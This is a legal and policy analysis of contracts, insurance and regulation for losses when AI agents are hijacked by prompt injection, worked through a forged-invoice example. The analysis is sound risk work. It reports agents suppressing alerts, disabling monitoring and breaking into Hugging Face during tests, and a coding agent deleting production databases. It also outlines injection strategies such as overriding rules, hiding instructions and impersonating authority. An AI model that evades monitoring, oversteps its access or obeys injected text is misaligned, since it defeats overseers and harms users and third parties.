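A buyer that knew before signing how often prompt injection succeeded against the agent will find it hard to claim that the vendor deceived it about that risk. An acceptance test before signing can also reduce the buyer's warranty protection. Where an American court treats the software as goods, implied warranties don't cover defects that an examination should have revealed if the buyer examined the goods before signing or refused the seller's invitation to do so. Standard terms usually disclaim implied warranties anyway.

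Whether a buyer can enforce an express warranty it had reason to doubt can depend on who disclosed the problem. In CBS v. Ziff-Davis (1990), New York's highest court let a buyer enforce a warranty even though it had doubted the seller's figures before completing the purchase, because the buyer had paid for the promise. Galli v. Metz (1992), a federal appeals decision under New York law, added an exception. If the seller itself discloses facts that contradict the warranty, a buyer that goes ahead with full knowledge generally gives up the claim unless it expressly preserves its rights.

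Suppose the vendor warrants that no email can make its agent change a supplier's record. If the manufacturer has read about successful injections only in the model provider's system card, it can probably still enforce the warranty. If the vendor gave it a test report showing that 2% of such attacks succeeded, the manufacturer may have lost the claim by signing. The contract can prevent this by stating that the buyer's knowledge, from any source, does not limit the warranties. German sales law is stricter, because a buyer that knows of a defect when it signs generally has no claim for it.

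Under the standard terms, a buyer cannot recover indirect losses by arguing that disclosure made them foreseeable. Ordinary contract law can make a party liable for an unusual loss if it had reason to foresee that loss at signing. But OpenAI's terms exclude indirect losses even if it knew such damage was possible, and Anthropic's exclude them even if the damage was foreseeable.

The rate is more useful to the buyer in negotiating the price. On the earlier estimate, a vendor that took on the whole loss could expect to pay $10,000 a year with the stronger model and $155,000 with the weaker one. A moderate increase in its $60,000 fee would cover the loss with the stronger model but not with the weaker one. A vendor that advertises a very low rate but refuses to bear any injection loss at any price either fears one attack on all its customers at once or doubts that the figure describes its product,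 and the manufacturer should ask which.

### Limits that courts will not enforce

Courts usually enforce the liability caps that companies agree to, but they make exceptions for serious misconduct. In Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher disregarded signals from a burning skyscraper, and New York's highest court held that contractual limits could not protect the company from liability for gross negligence. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products (2025), the state's supreme court refused to enforce limits on damages for wilful injury, but it allowed companies to limit damages for a pure breach of contract.

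The invoice theft will seldom meet these tests. Selling an agent with a known 2% attack success rate is neither wilful injury nor extreme carelessness, particularly if the vendor disclosed the rate. Leaving a reported exploit in place while customers lose money comes much closer to meeting them. Courts can also strike down grossly unfair terms, but they rarely do so when the customer is a company that could have bought elsewhere.

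German law protects business customers more when the seller uses standard terms. The seller generally can't exclude liability for gross negligence, and if it breaches an essential duty, any liability cap must be high enough to cover the typical foreseeable loss. A published injection rate could help the buyer because it makes a misdirected payment a foreseeable result of using the agent, and a €60,000 cap may be too low for an agent that queues €300,000 of payments in a single batch. But a German manufacturer gets this protection only if German law governs the contract, and Anthropic's terms specify Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area.

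Nor does a cap bind outsiders such as the unpaid suppliers, or reduce what a maker owes under the EU's product liability rules.

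## Insuring injection losses

Under OpenAI's standard terms, the manufacturer would bear at least $340,000 of the $400,000 theft unless it could prove gross negligence, so it will probably turn to its insurers. A company of its size may hold several policies that could apply, but few of them mention AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover, which neither names nor excludes AI losses. Silent cover can still pay, but only if the loss fits wording that insurers wrote for losses caused by thieves, hackers and careless employees.

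### Which policy responds

Different policies cover the $300,000 in stolen payments and the leaked bank details.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Stolen payments | Leaked details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Theft of the company's own money | The most likely to pay, often up to a low limit | No |
| Cyber | Security failures and data breaches | Only if it includes payment fraud | The most likely to pay |
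| Professional liability, including technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims over faulty services or software | The vendor's policy, if the manufacturer has a valid claim against the vendor | The same |
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some claims over advertising | No | Rarely |

Insurers are cautious about confirming such a table. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM. The report names payment fraud and data breaches among the AI losses that involve different policies, but does not specify which policy pays for each. The insurer Chubb also warns that a single AI incident can trigger several policies. The manufacturer should therefore notify all its insurers promptly, even those it expects to refuse payment.

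The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that coverage typically depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than on whether AI was involved. If an unpaid supplier sues for its invoice, for example, the claim is for an ordinary debt, which liability insurance rarely covers.

### Stolen money and voluntary payment

A crime insurer may object that nobody stole the money, because the manufacturer's own clerk sent it. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes (2026) expects insurers and policyholders to argue over whether such transfers are voluntary or fraudulent. Rosanes cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent about $25 million to criminals after deepfake video calls.

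American courts have disagreed on whether computer fraud insurance covers payments that a company's own staff were tricked into making. In American Tooling Center v. Travelers (2018), a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to someone who had posed as a supplier and emailed new bank details. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer's computer fraud cover applied. In Apache v. Great American (2016), another appeals court rejected a similar claim. An employee had tried to verify the new bank details by phone, but called the number on a forged letter. The court treated the fraudster's email as incidental to payments that the company had authorised.

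The manufacturer's case may be slightly stronger than either of these, because the attacker's email made a computer change the supplier's record without any employee deciding to. But the clerk still released the payment, so the insurer can make the same objection.

Many insurers now cover such payments under a separate extension for social engineering, often with a much lower limit. A company that uses an agent may struggle to meet the extension's conditions. Some policies require the fraudster to have deceived an *employee*, and the insurer could argue that the fraudster deceived only software. Others require somebody to have phoned the supplier before changing its bank details. A company that skips the approval step may therefore not be insured for the loss.

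### Leaked data and unauthorised access

Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, gives the example of a prompt injection that tricks a hospital chatbot into sharing patients' health information. The hospital then has to pay for an investigation, lawyers and patient notifications. Coalition warns that traditional cyber cover may be inadequate in such a case unless the policy has clear wording on AI.

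Cyber policies commonly pay after a security failure such as unauthorised access to a computer system. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a grey area whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access. An insurer can argue that the attacker never accessed the system, because he only sent an email to an inbox open to strangers, and the agent then used the credentials its owner had given it. The policyholder can reply that the attacker used the system to obtain data he had no permission to see. Jeremy King, a policyholder lawyer, raises the same concern about losses that do not come from typical hacking in Lowenstein Sandler's *Insurance and the Evolving AI Landscape*.

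The policyholder probably has the better argument. American courts generally interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer that wrote it, and a prompt injection involves an attacker. Leung and colleagues also expect prompt injections to remain mainly cyber claims. A claim is harder to make when an agent causes a loss without an attacker. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes a coding agent that used a valid access token to delete PocketOS's production databases in nine seconds.

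Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August, reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language. Insurers are mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE says its cyber policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. That leaves open whether an email that tricks an agent is a conventional incident, so a policyholder should get the answer in writing.

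### The exclusions of January 2026

Other kinds of insurance have instead moved toward excluding AI losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for much of the American market. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 is for separate product liability policies.

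These forms don't affect the stolen payments, which general liability would not have covered anyway. They matter more to a company whose voice assistant makes a boiler scald a child. The ISO definition, quoted by Trout and colleagues, applies to models "with the ability to create content or responses". A language model that sends commands to a boiler fits that description, even though the injury comes from the command rather than from anything a person reads. The company could therefore owe the family compensation and have no insurance to pay it.

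W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. Leung and colleagues judge that it excludes 39 of the 55 AI threats they examined. Such an exclusion in the agent vendor's professional liability policy could indirectly affect the manufacturer. If the vendor had promised to pay up to $300,000 after a security failure, the manufacturer could collect only what the vendor could pay from its own assets.

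Policyholders can easily miss these changes. Fenwick notes that insurers may also narrow cover by revising definitions and application questions, without adding anything labelled an AI exclusion. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

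Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% exclusions. These figures look more encouraging, but they describe what insurers advertise, not how many companies have bought each product. A company can receive an exclusion automatically at renewal, but usually has to ask for affirmative cover.

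### New policies for agents

In November 2026 the American insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy covers "adversarial manipulation" and cases where an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. It may pay for investigating the incident, isolating the agent and recovering from direct transaction losses, and can also cover claims by outsiders.

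This fits the invoice theft much better than an ordinary cyber policy, because the manufacturer would not have to prove unauthorised access. The insurer could still dispute whether the loss was "direct", since the agent changed the bank details but the clerk sent the money. One of Cowbell's examples avoids that problem because it involves an accounts-payable agent that releases duplicate payments without human approval. Cowbell's announcement does not state coverage limits. The policy is "non-admitted", which generally means that state regulators have not approved its wording and that state guarantee funds will not pay claims if the insurer fails.

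Other insurers do publish limits. Leung and colleagues list maximums of $50 million from AIUC and $25 million from Armilla, which raised its limit in January, but individual customers may get much less. Salangsang warns that a $5 million cyber policy with AI cover as an extra might provide only $500,000 for an AI claim.

ElevenLabs has bought insurance for its voice agents, using its AIUC-1 certificate as supporting evidence. Customers of an insured vendor should ask whose losses the policy covers. If it covers only the vendor's legal liability, and the contract caps that liability at $60,000, the customer can get no more than that from the insurer, even if the policy limit is $50 million.

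*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that avoids most disputes over wording. The agent's provider deposits money and makes promises that software can check, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list. If the logs show a broken promise, the customer receives a fixed sum. The system detected violations in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents kept better records. The sum does not depend on the size of the loss, so a company that lost $300,000 might receive only $10,000.

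### Turning test results into a premium

An insurer normally sets its prices from past claims, but it has very few for AI agents. Trout and colleagues propose this formula instead:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The table applies it to the invoice agent with the stronger model and no approval step. With 100 attacks a year and a 0.2% success rate, the expected loss is $10,000. The last four values are invented.

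| Term | Meaning | Main evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of an incident | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, and red-teaming | $50,000 |
| Probability | Chance of an incident per unit of use | Performance evaluations, until there are enough claims | 0.001% per invoice |
| Exposure | How much the company uses the agent | Usage records, or revenue as a rough substitute | 20,000 invoices |
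| System specifications | Autonomy, permissions and safeguards | Audits and technical documents | 0.8 |
| Sector | How costly errors are in that business | Experience in the sector | 1.2 |
| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for losses that hit many customers together | Catastrophe scenarios | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's share of the premium | The insurer's own target | 10% |

The premium would be about $13,300 a year with the stronger model and about $207,000 with the weaker one, which is more than the $120,000 a year that the agent saves. The formula has no separate term for commissions and the cost of handling claims. If those took another 30% of the premium, the premium with the stronger model would rise to $20,000.

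The benchmark's 0.2% is a rate per attack, but this formula requires a rate per invoice. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for triage and comparing systems, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. An insurer could reasonably use the July results to decide which applicants need a closer look.

For pricing, they prefer two kinds of test on the customer's own system. A performance evaluation measures how often the agent fails in normal use, which gives the probability of failure. Red-teaming, in which testers try to break the agent, shows how bad a failure could be, which helps to estimate severity. In the invoice case, red-teamers might discover that one email can redirect payments meant for 400 suppliers.

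Prompt injection does not fit neatly into this division. Trout and colleagues define performance evaluations as non-adversarial, so such a test might contain no malicious emails, and the estimated probability of an injection loss would then be zero. Red-teaming exposes the agent to far more attacks than it will normally receive. An insurer would have to combine the red team's success rate with a separate estimate of how many attacks arrive.

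They also want insurers to charge less when a customer has stronger safeguards, and especially to distinguish deterministic designs such as CaMeL from filters that a creative attacker can get past. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%. Even 25% may be too little for a good deterministic safeguard. An approval step that always works cuts the manufacturer's expected loss by 98%, but a 25% discount would save it about $3,300, barely more than the $3,000 it spends each year on phone calls. The insurer must also avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the filters were on during the test, the measured probability already reflects them, and a further discount would make the premium too low.

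The lead author works for AIUC, an underwriter that also runs the kind of tests the plan recommends. That is a reason to question how often customers need new tests and who should run them. The co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the plan, they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### Pricing from records of what agents did

Xu and colleagues would set the premium from an agent's traces, the step-by-step records of the tools it used. Their formula is

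*P* = (1 + θ) × E[*L*] + λ × CVaR₉₅(*L*).

E[*L*] is the expected loss that the policy would cover, and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ to cover its ordinary costs and λ to charge for the risk of a very large loss. For a year of the invoice agent with the stronger model, E[*L*] is $10,000 and CVaR₉₅ is about $69,000, if attacks succeed independently. With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the premium is about $18,900. The approval step would reduce the premium to less than $400, because it reduces losses in the worst years as well as the average loss.

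In the simulation, charging every customer of a product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700, and this method reduced it to $569. Under the uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial companies received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

The $569 figure is weak evidence of how well the method would price real policies. No insurer has published claim histories for agents, so Xu and colleagues simulated the customers and assigned losses by their own rules. The method then predicted those losses from much the same information the rules had used. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they audited, which suggests that the rules are sensible but not that actual claims would follow them. On 5,000 real coding traces, the method's risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with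 50% for guessing.

Traces are still useful evidence because they show what the agent does for this customer. But a company may have a year of clean traces only because nobody attacked it, so they are weak evidence of the agent's resistance to prompt injection. An insurer could use traces to measure exposure and permissions, and adversarial tests to estimate how often attacks succeed. Both work better for an agent with a narrow job. Xu and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent is not insurable as such, because its past tasks reveal too little about the next one.

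### When one attack reaches many policyholders

Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the manufacturer, each with an expected loss of $10,000. If their losses are independent, the total will be between about $8.6 million and $11.4 million in roughly 95% of years, so the insurer knows fairly well how much money it needs.

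Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds an email that works on the model all 1,000 companies use, and that each loses an extra $50,000 before anyone can stop it. This adds only $500 to the expected loss per policy, but the insurer must be able to pay about $60 million in that year. Selling more policies does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

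*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²,

where *q* is the probability of a shared failure, *S* the average loss per policy in a year with one, and *I* the average in a year without one. Here the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, cannot fall below about $5,000 per policy, or half the ordinary expected loss, however many companies the insurer covers.

Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Salangsang cites an Aon executive who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake.

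Such an event has not yet happened. Trout and colleagues point out that developers can fix models quickly and that many vendors keep a second provider's model in reserve. A reserve model helps during an outage but may not stop an injection, because some attacks transfer between models, as Gray Swan's benchmark shows. Deterministic safeguards, such as payment limits, are more useful. If half of the 1,000 companies have a working payment limit, the same email can compromise the agents at every company but cause serious losses only at the other half. An insurer should therefore record the permissions and payment limits of its customers' agents, as well as which model they use.

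For now, insurers mostly control this risk with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the upstream model, including "systemic defects". That could exclude many of the losses a buyer wants injection cover for. To find the cause of a loss, they suggest running the same input through the model without the vendor's software. If a forged email led to a theft and the model still follows the email's instructions in this test, the insurer could call the theft an upstream failure and refuse to pay. A fairer exclusion would apply only when the same attack causes losses at many companies and those losses exceed a stated total.

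Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across an insurer's whole portfolio. They expect companies with similar risks to experiment with insurers they own jointly before larger pools and catastrophe bonds develop.

### What an applicant must disclose

A company that wants cover has to answer the insurer's questions about its agents. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that insurers are considering access controls, AI policies and staff training. A wrong answer can be worse for the company than a high attack success rate, because the company can lose its cover.

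In most American states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start if the applicant made a material misstatement, meaning one that would have affected the insurer's decision or price. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, alleging that the company had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

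English law goes further and requires a business to volunteer material facts that it knows or ought to know. If an honest mistake by the business led the insurer to charge half the proper premium, the insurer can pay only half the claim, or $150,000 of the $300,000 stolen. If the insurer would have refused the risk, it can reject the claim but must return the premium. In Germany, an applicant generally has to disclose only what the insurer asked about in writing.

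The model provider's published rate is unlikely to cause trouble, since the insurer can read the same system card. But outsiders can't see the manufacturer's own test results. Suppose that 4 of its 300 test emails succeeded and the vendor repaired two of the causes. If the insurance application asks whether the agent has failed a security test, "no" would be false, and "yes, but fixed" would omit the causes that remain. The safest answer is to attach the test report and list those causes.

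A loss from prompt injection can remain uncertain enough to insure even after the agent's attack success rate is disclosed. A company that knows 2% of attacks succeed still doesn't know whether it will lose anything this year. It is in a weaker position if it knows of a working exploit against its own agent and doesn't fix it, because insurers often exclude claims that arise from circumstances the applicant already knew about.

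In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the policyholder lawyer David Halbreich explains that disclosures about AI governance can become warranties that an insurer uses to deny a claim. If the manufacturer writes that a second employee phones the supplier before *every* change of bank details, one skipped call could put the cover at risk. It should write instead that its procedure requires the call, and state how often staff missed one in its own tests. Whoever signs the form should first check the answers with the people who run the agent.

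### A checklist for reading the policy

Salangsang recommends checking a company's worst AI incident against all of its insurance policies and asking where two insurers would each expect the other to pay. The manufacturer can do this with the $400,000 theft and ask its broker to get each insurer's answers in writing before renewal.

| Part of the policy | What to check |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Does it cover an agent misled by text it was allowed to read, without unauthorised access? |
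| Kind of attack | Does "manipulation" include a false statement as well as a hidden command? |
| Stolen money | Does it cover the company's own money, even if an employee released the payment? |
| Required checks | Does cover depend on a phone call or another approval, and what happens if someone skips it? |
| AI exclusions | What did the last two renewals add, including changes to definitions? |
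| Failures of the model | Could the insurer treat every successful injection as a defect in the upstream model? |
| Limit for AI losses | How much is it, and do legal and investigation costs reduce it? |
| Number of events | Do six payments caused by one email count as one loss or six? With a $100,000 limit and a $10,000 deductible per loss, the insurer would pay $100,000 or $240,000 of the $300,000 stolen |
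| Dates | Must the attack, its discovery and the claim all fall within the policy period? |
| Changes | Must the company tell the insurer when the vendor replaces the model or the agent gets new permissions? |
| Application | Which answers become part of the contract, and are they still true? |

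## What regulators could require

A legislature that wants to reduce losses from prompt injection could require companies to publish how often attacks on their agents succeed, set a maximum attack success rate for risky uses, or restrict what agents may do without approval. It could also make a company pay for every loss, or reduce liability for companies that meet a standard.

| Rule | Does it reach whoever could prevent the loss? | Does it survive new attacks? | How could a firm game it? | Cost to small firms | Does it compensate victims? |
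|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory publication | Only if it covers agent vendors as well as model providers | Partly, since results go out of date | By testing with a weak attacker | Moderate, or low if a public body runs the test | No |
| Maximum rate | Partly, since it ignores payment limits | No | By training on the test | High | No |
| Design rules | Yes | Yes, if ordinary software enforces them | By splitting payments or showing unclear approval screens | Low to moderate | No |
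| Strict liability | Yes, if it falls on the vendor | Yes | By selling through a company with few assets | High without insurance | Yes, if the firm can pay |
| Reduced liability | Only if the standard covers permissions | Only as well as the standard does | By complying on paper | Moderate | No, it reduces what they can claim |

### What state laws on frontier models cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. None of these laws requires developers to test for prompt injection or publish how often it succeeds.

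The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon such as a biological one, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

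| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

These laws would cover almost no losses from prompt injection. At $50,000 per theft, an attacker would have to steal from more than 20,000 companies in a single incident to pass the $1 billion threshold. Even then, the developer could argue that the thefts had human oversight because a clerk released each payment.

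All three laws also require a report when "loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, however few people are hurt. A developer might therefore have to report an incident in which a voice assistant scalds one child, but not a $900 million theft. It is unclear whether a model that follows injected instructions meets the definition of "loss of control."

A near miss would probably go unreported too. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. If a researcher showed that one email could hijack thousands of agents, the finding might not have to be reported. The duty to report also applies only to the frontier developer, so neither the invoice agent's vendor nor the manufacturer would have to report anything.

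Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These terms are stricter than AIUC's because AIUC sells insurance tied to its own certificates. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the act and the developer's own published framework for catastrophic risks, so the audit would cover prompt injection only if that framework did.

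The manufacturer could not sue under the Illinois act, and IRMI notes that New York's act also gives no private right to sue. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the money goes to the state.

### Compulsory publication

California's legislature found that voluntary reports were too inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Reported injection rates are inconsistent too. A common format would have to standardize the attacks, number of attempts and safeguards, and cover the agent as customers receive it. It should also give results for each scenario, so that insurers can see how successful attacks cluster. Illinois already requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form, and a legislature could require those summaries to include injection results.

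The rule would need a wider scope than current state laws, whose heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to the California State Assembly. The invoice agent's vendor, which has $12 million in revenue and no frontier model of its own, would be exempt under either version, even though it decides what the agent can do. The vendor could probably afford the $7,500 test described earlier, but a company with three employees might not.

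### Does liability make firms publish less?

A lawsuit from November 2026 shows why a developer might hesitate to publish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in which agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case raises the same problem about evidence as a prompt injection case would, although no outsider had tricked the agents.

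As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In another, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI cites its detailed public reports as evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

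Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the claim succeeds, partial disclosure could be riskier than full disclosure. But a cautious lawyer might advise vendors to run fewer tests, which would be worse. A vendor that never tests its agent has no bad results to publish or conceal, and it can still compete with one that admits to a 2% failure rate.

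Regulators could **require firms to publish** how often prompt injection attacks succeed against their agents. Publishing this rate would hurt a firm less than it does now, because every competitor would have to publish one too. But firms could still choose how hard to test, and many would publish results from a weak attacker. The regulator would therefore have to supply the attacks or approve the attacker.

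**Protecting test results from use in lawsuits** has a precedent in road safety. American states were reluctant to list their most dangerous roads for a federal safety programme, because crash victims could use the lists against them. Congress barred the use of that material in damages suits, and the Supreme Court upheld the bar in Pierce County v. Guillen (2003). The court also held that the bar does not cover records that another agency collected for its own purposes, such as a sheriff's accident reports.

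A similar rule for agents could keep the injection rates that vendors must report out of negligence claims, while still admitting evidence of specific exploits. Victims would lose little, because they can easily show by other means that prompt injection is foreseeable. They could still use more helpful evidence, such as an email warning the vendor about a working attack three months before the theft. The protection should end if the vendor misstates its rate in advertising. It should also bind both sides, so that a vendor can't cite a low rate that its customer isn't allowed to challenge.

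The main objection is that a claimant sometimes needs the rate, for example to show that a model is far easier to hijack than its competitors. An independent tester could supply that rate.

The three state laws offer much weaker protection. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but a claimant can seek the same facts from the developer. Illinois's act also preserves duties under other laws, so a developer that publishes everything the act requires can still lose a negligence case.

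**Independent testing** takes the decision away from the developer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers support a research body like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. They also want compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST for other reports. They would model the database on NASA's aviation reporting system, under which pilots who report their own mistakes receive limited protection from penalties.

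Crash ratings offer some encouragement. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Some of that difference may come from other features of the cars or from who drives them.

The same programme shows how manufacturers respond to a known test. In 2012 IIHS began crashing cars into a barrier at the driver's front corner, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating.

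Injection tests would need to change much more often than car crash tests, because attackers adapt to defenses. They would also need to cover several kinds of attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, three common strategies each succeeded in 3.4% of attempts: openly overriding the rules, hiding instructions in legitimate material, and impersonating someone with authority. A test that included only one of these would miss attacks that work just as often.

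Breach notification laws, which make companies tell people when their data leaks, have had a smaller measured effect. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that such laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. These laws are a closer comparison for incident reports than for success rates, because people learn of a breach only after it happens. Speed would matter more for incident reports than for breach notices, because a supplier that learns within a day of a forged change to its bank details can still stop the payment.

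### A maximum rate for certain uses

None of the three state laws sets a maximum injection rate. Such a limit is attractive because it would let a regulator ban an agent with a 30% rate from handling payments before a theft occurs.

If the limit were a 1% attack success rate per attempt, Opus 5 without filters would have passed the coding test in July, with 0.56%, and failed it in September, with 90.93%, mainly because the attacker had improved. A regulator that kept the July test would be certifying resistance to old attacks, but updating the test could suddenly make an unchanged product unlawful.

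Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that current research on defences addresses "a shrinking fraction of future attack surfaces". If they are right, a limit based on today's hidden commands would cover less of the problem each year. Proving compliance would also be expensive. The test described earlier for a rate below 0.1% costs about $75,000, so a vendor that changes its model three times a year and retests each time would spend about $225,000. A large vendor could afford that, but it is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that brings in $1 million.

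A limit could still be useful, for instance to keep the least resistant models out of medical or payment systems. It should not be the only condition for selling an agent, because a model that passes can empty an account if nothing caps its payments.

### Design rules

*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would create security standards for companies to follow. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that they operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The fiduciary requirement would help against agents designed to favour their makers, but it would do less against prompt injection, because a forged email can fool even an agent designed to put its user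 first.

A useful rule for payments could bar an agent that reads outsiders' messages from changing where money goes until someone confirms the change through a separate channel. The rule would cover both hidden commands and false statements, and it would not depend on the model. A small vendor could comply by providing an approval feature that is on by default.

A related rule already applies to banks in the euro area. Since October 2025, they have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. That check might have stopped the €40,000 theft. But business customers can opt out when they submit payments in batches, which is how the manufacturer's clerk pays invoices. A design rule for agents would need to prevent this kind of opt-out.

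### The Reasonable Agent Standard

In June 2026, Yao proposed turning such features into a test for negligence. Under the "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer would have taken reasonable care if its agent had four features. A court could look for them in the code, the logs and the interface, without judging whether the model's output was reasonable. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before technically risky steps. The standard would also require approval for steps with legal or financial consequences.

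| Required feature | How it would help in the invoice case | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before high-risk actions, including those that are irreversible, financially material or affect outsiders | The agent has to stop before changing the bank details | The agent describes the action, so a hijacked one could mislead the clerk |
| Information about sources and uncertainty | The clerk sees that the new account number came from an email | A hijacked model's own confidence estimate is worthless |
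| Regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal | A check against company records reveals that the finance director approved nothing | Updating a supplier record looks like ordinary work, so a general check may miss it |
| Tamper-evident logs | The parties can see which email caused the change | The firm most likely to face a claim often controls the logs |

The vendor would fail this test, because its agent changed the details without asking anyone. If the manufacturer had knowingly turned off the confirmation, it would bear part of the loss. Yao would also let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled them, which should discourage a vendor from recording too little.

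Yao does not discuss prompt injection, and applying the proposal to it gives an awkward result. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable when an agent takes a step toward a new goal, but would require the claimant to prove fault when the agent takes an unauthorised step toward the user's goal. If the email falsely states that the supplier has changed banks, updating the record is a step toward paying the supplier, so the claimant would have to prove fault. If hidden text tells the agent to send money to the attacker, the claimant could argue that the agent was pursuing a new goal and that strict liability applies. What the victim has to prove could therefore depend on the attacker's wording, even though the loss is €40,000 in both cases.

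A regulator could avoid this by treating both kinds of email alike and by requiring the accounting software, not the agent, to write the confirmation request. It would also have to limit the number of requests. Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmations. Nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions, and the manufacturer might recover nothing, even for a clear breach, in states where the economic loss rule bars its claim.

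### Strict liability

Some members of Congress want to increase liability for agents, though not necessarily to hold companies liable even when they were careful. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

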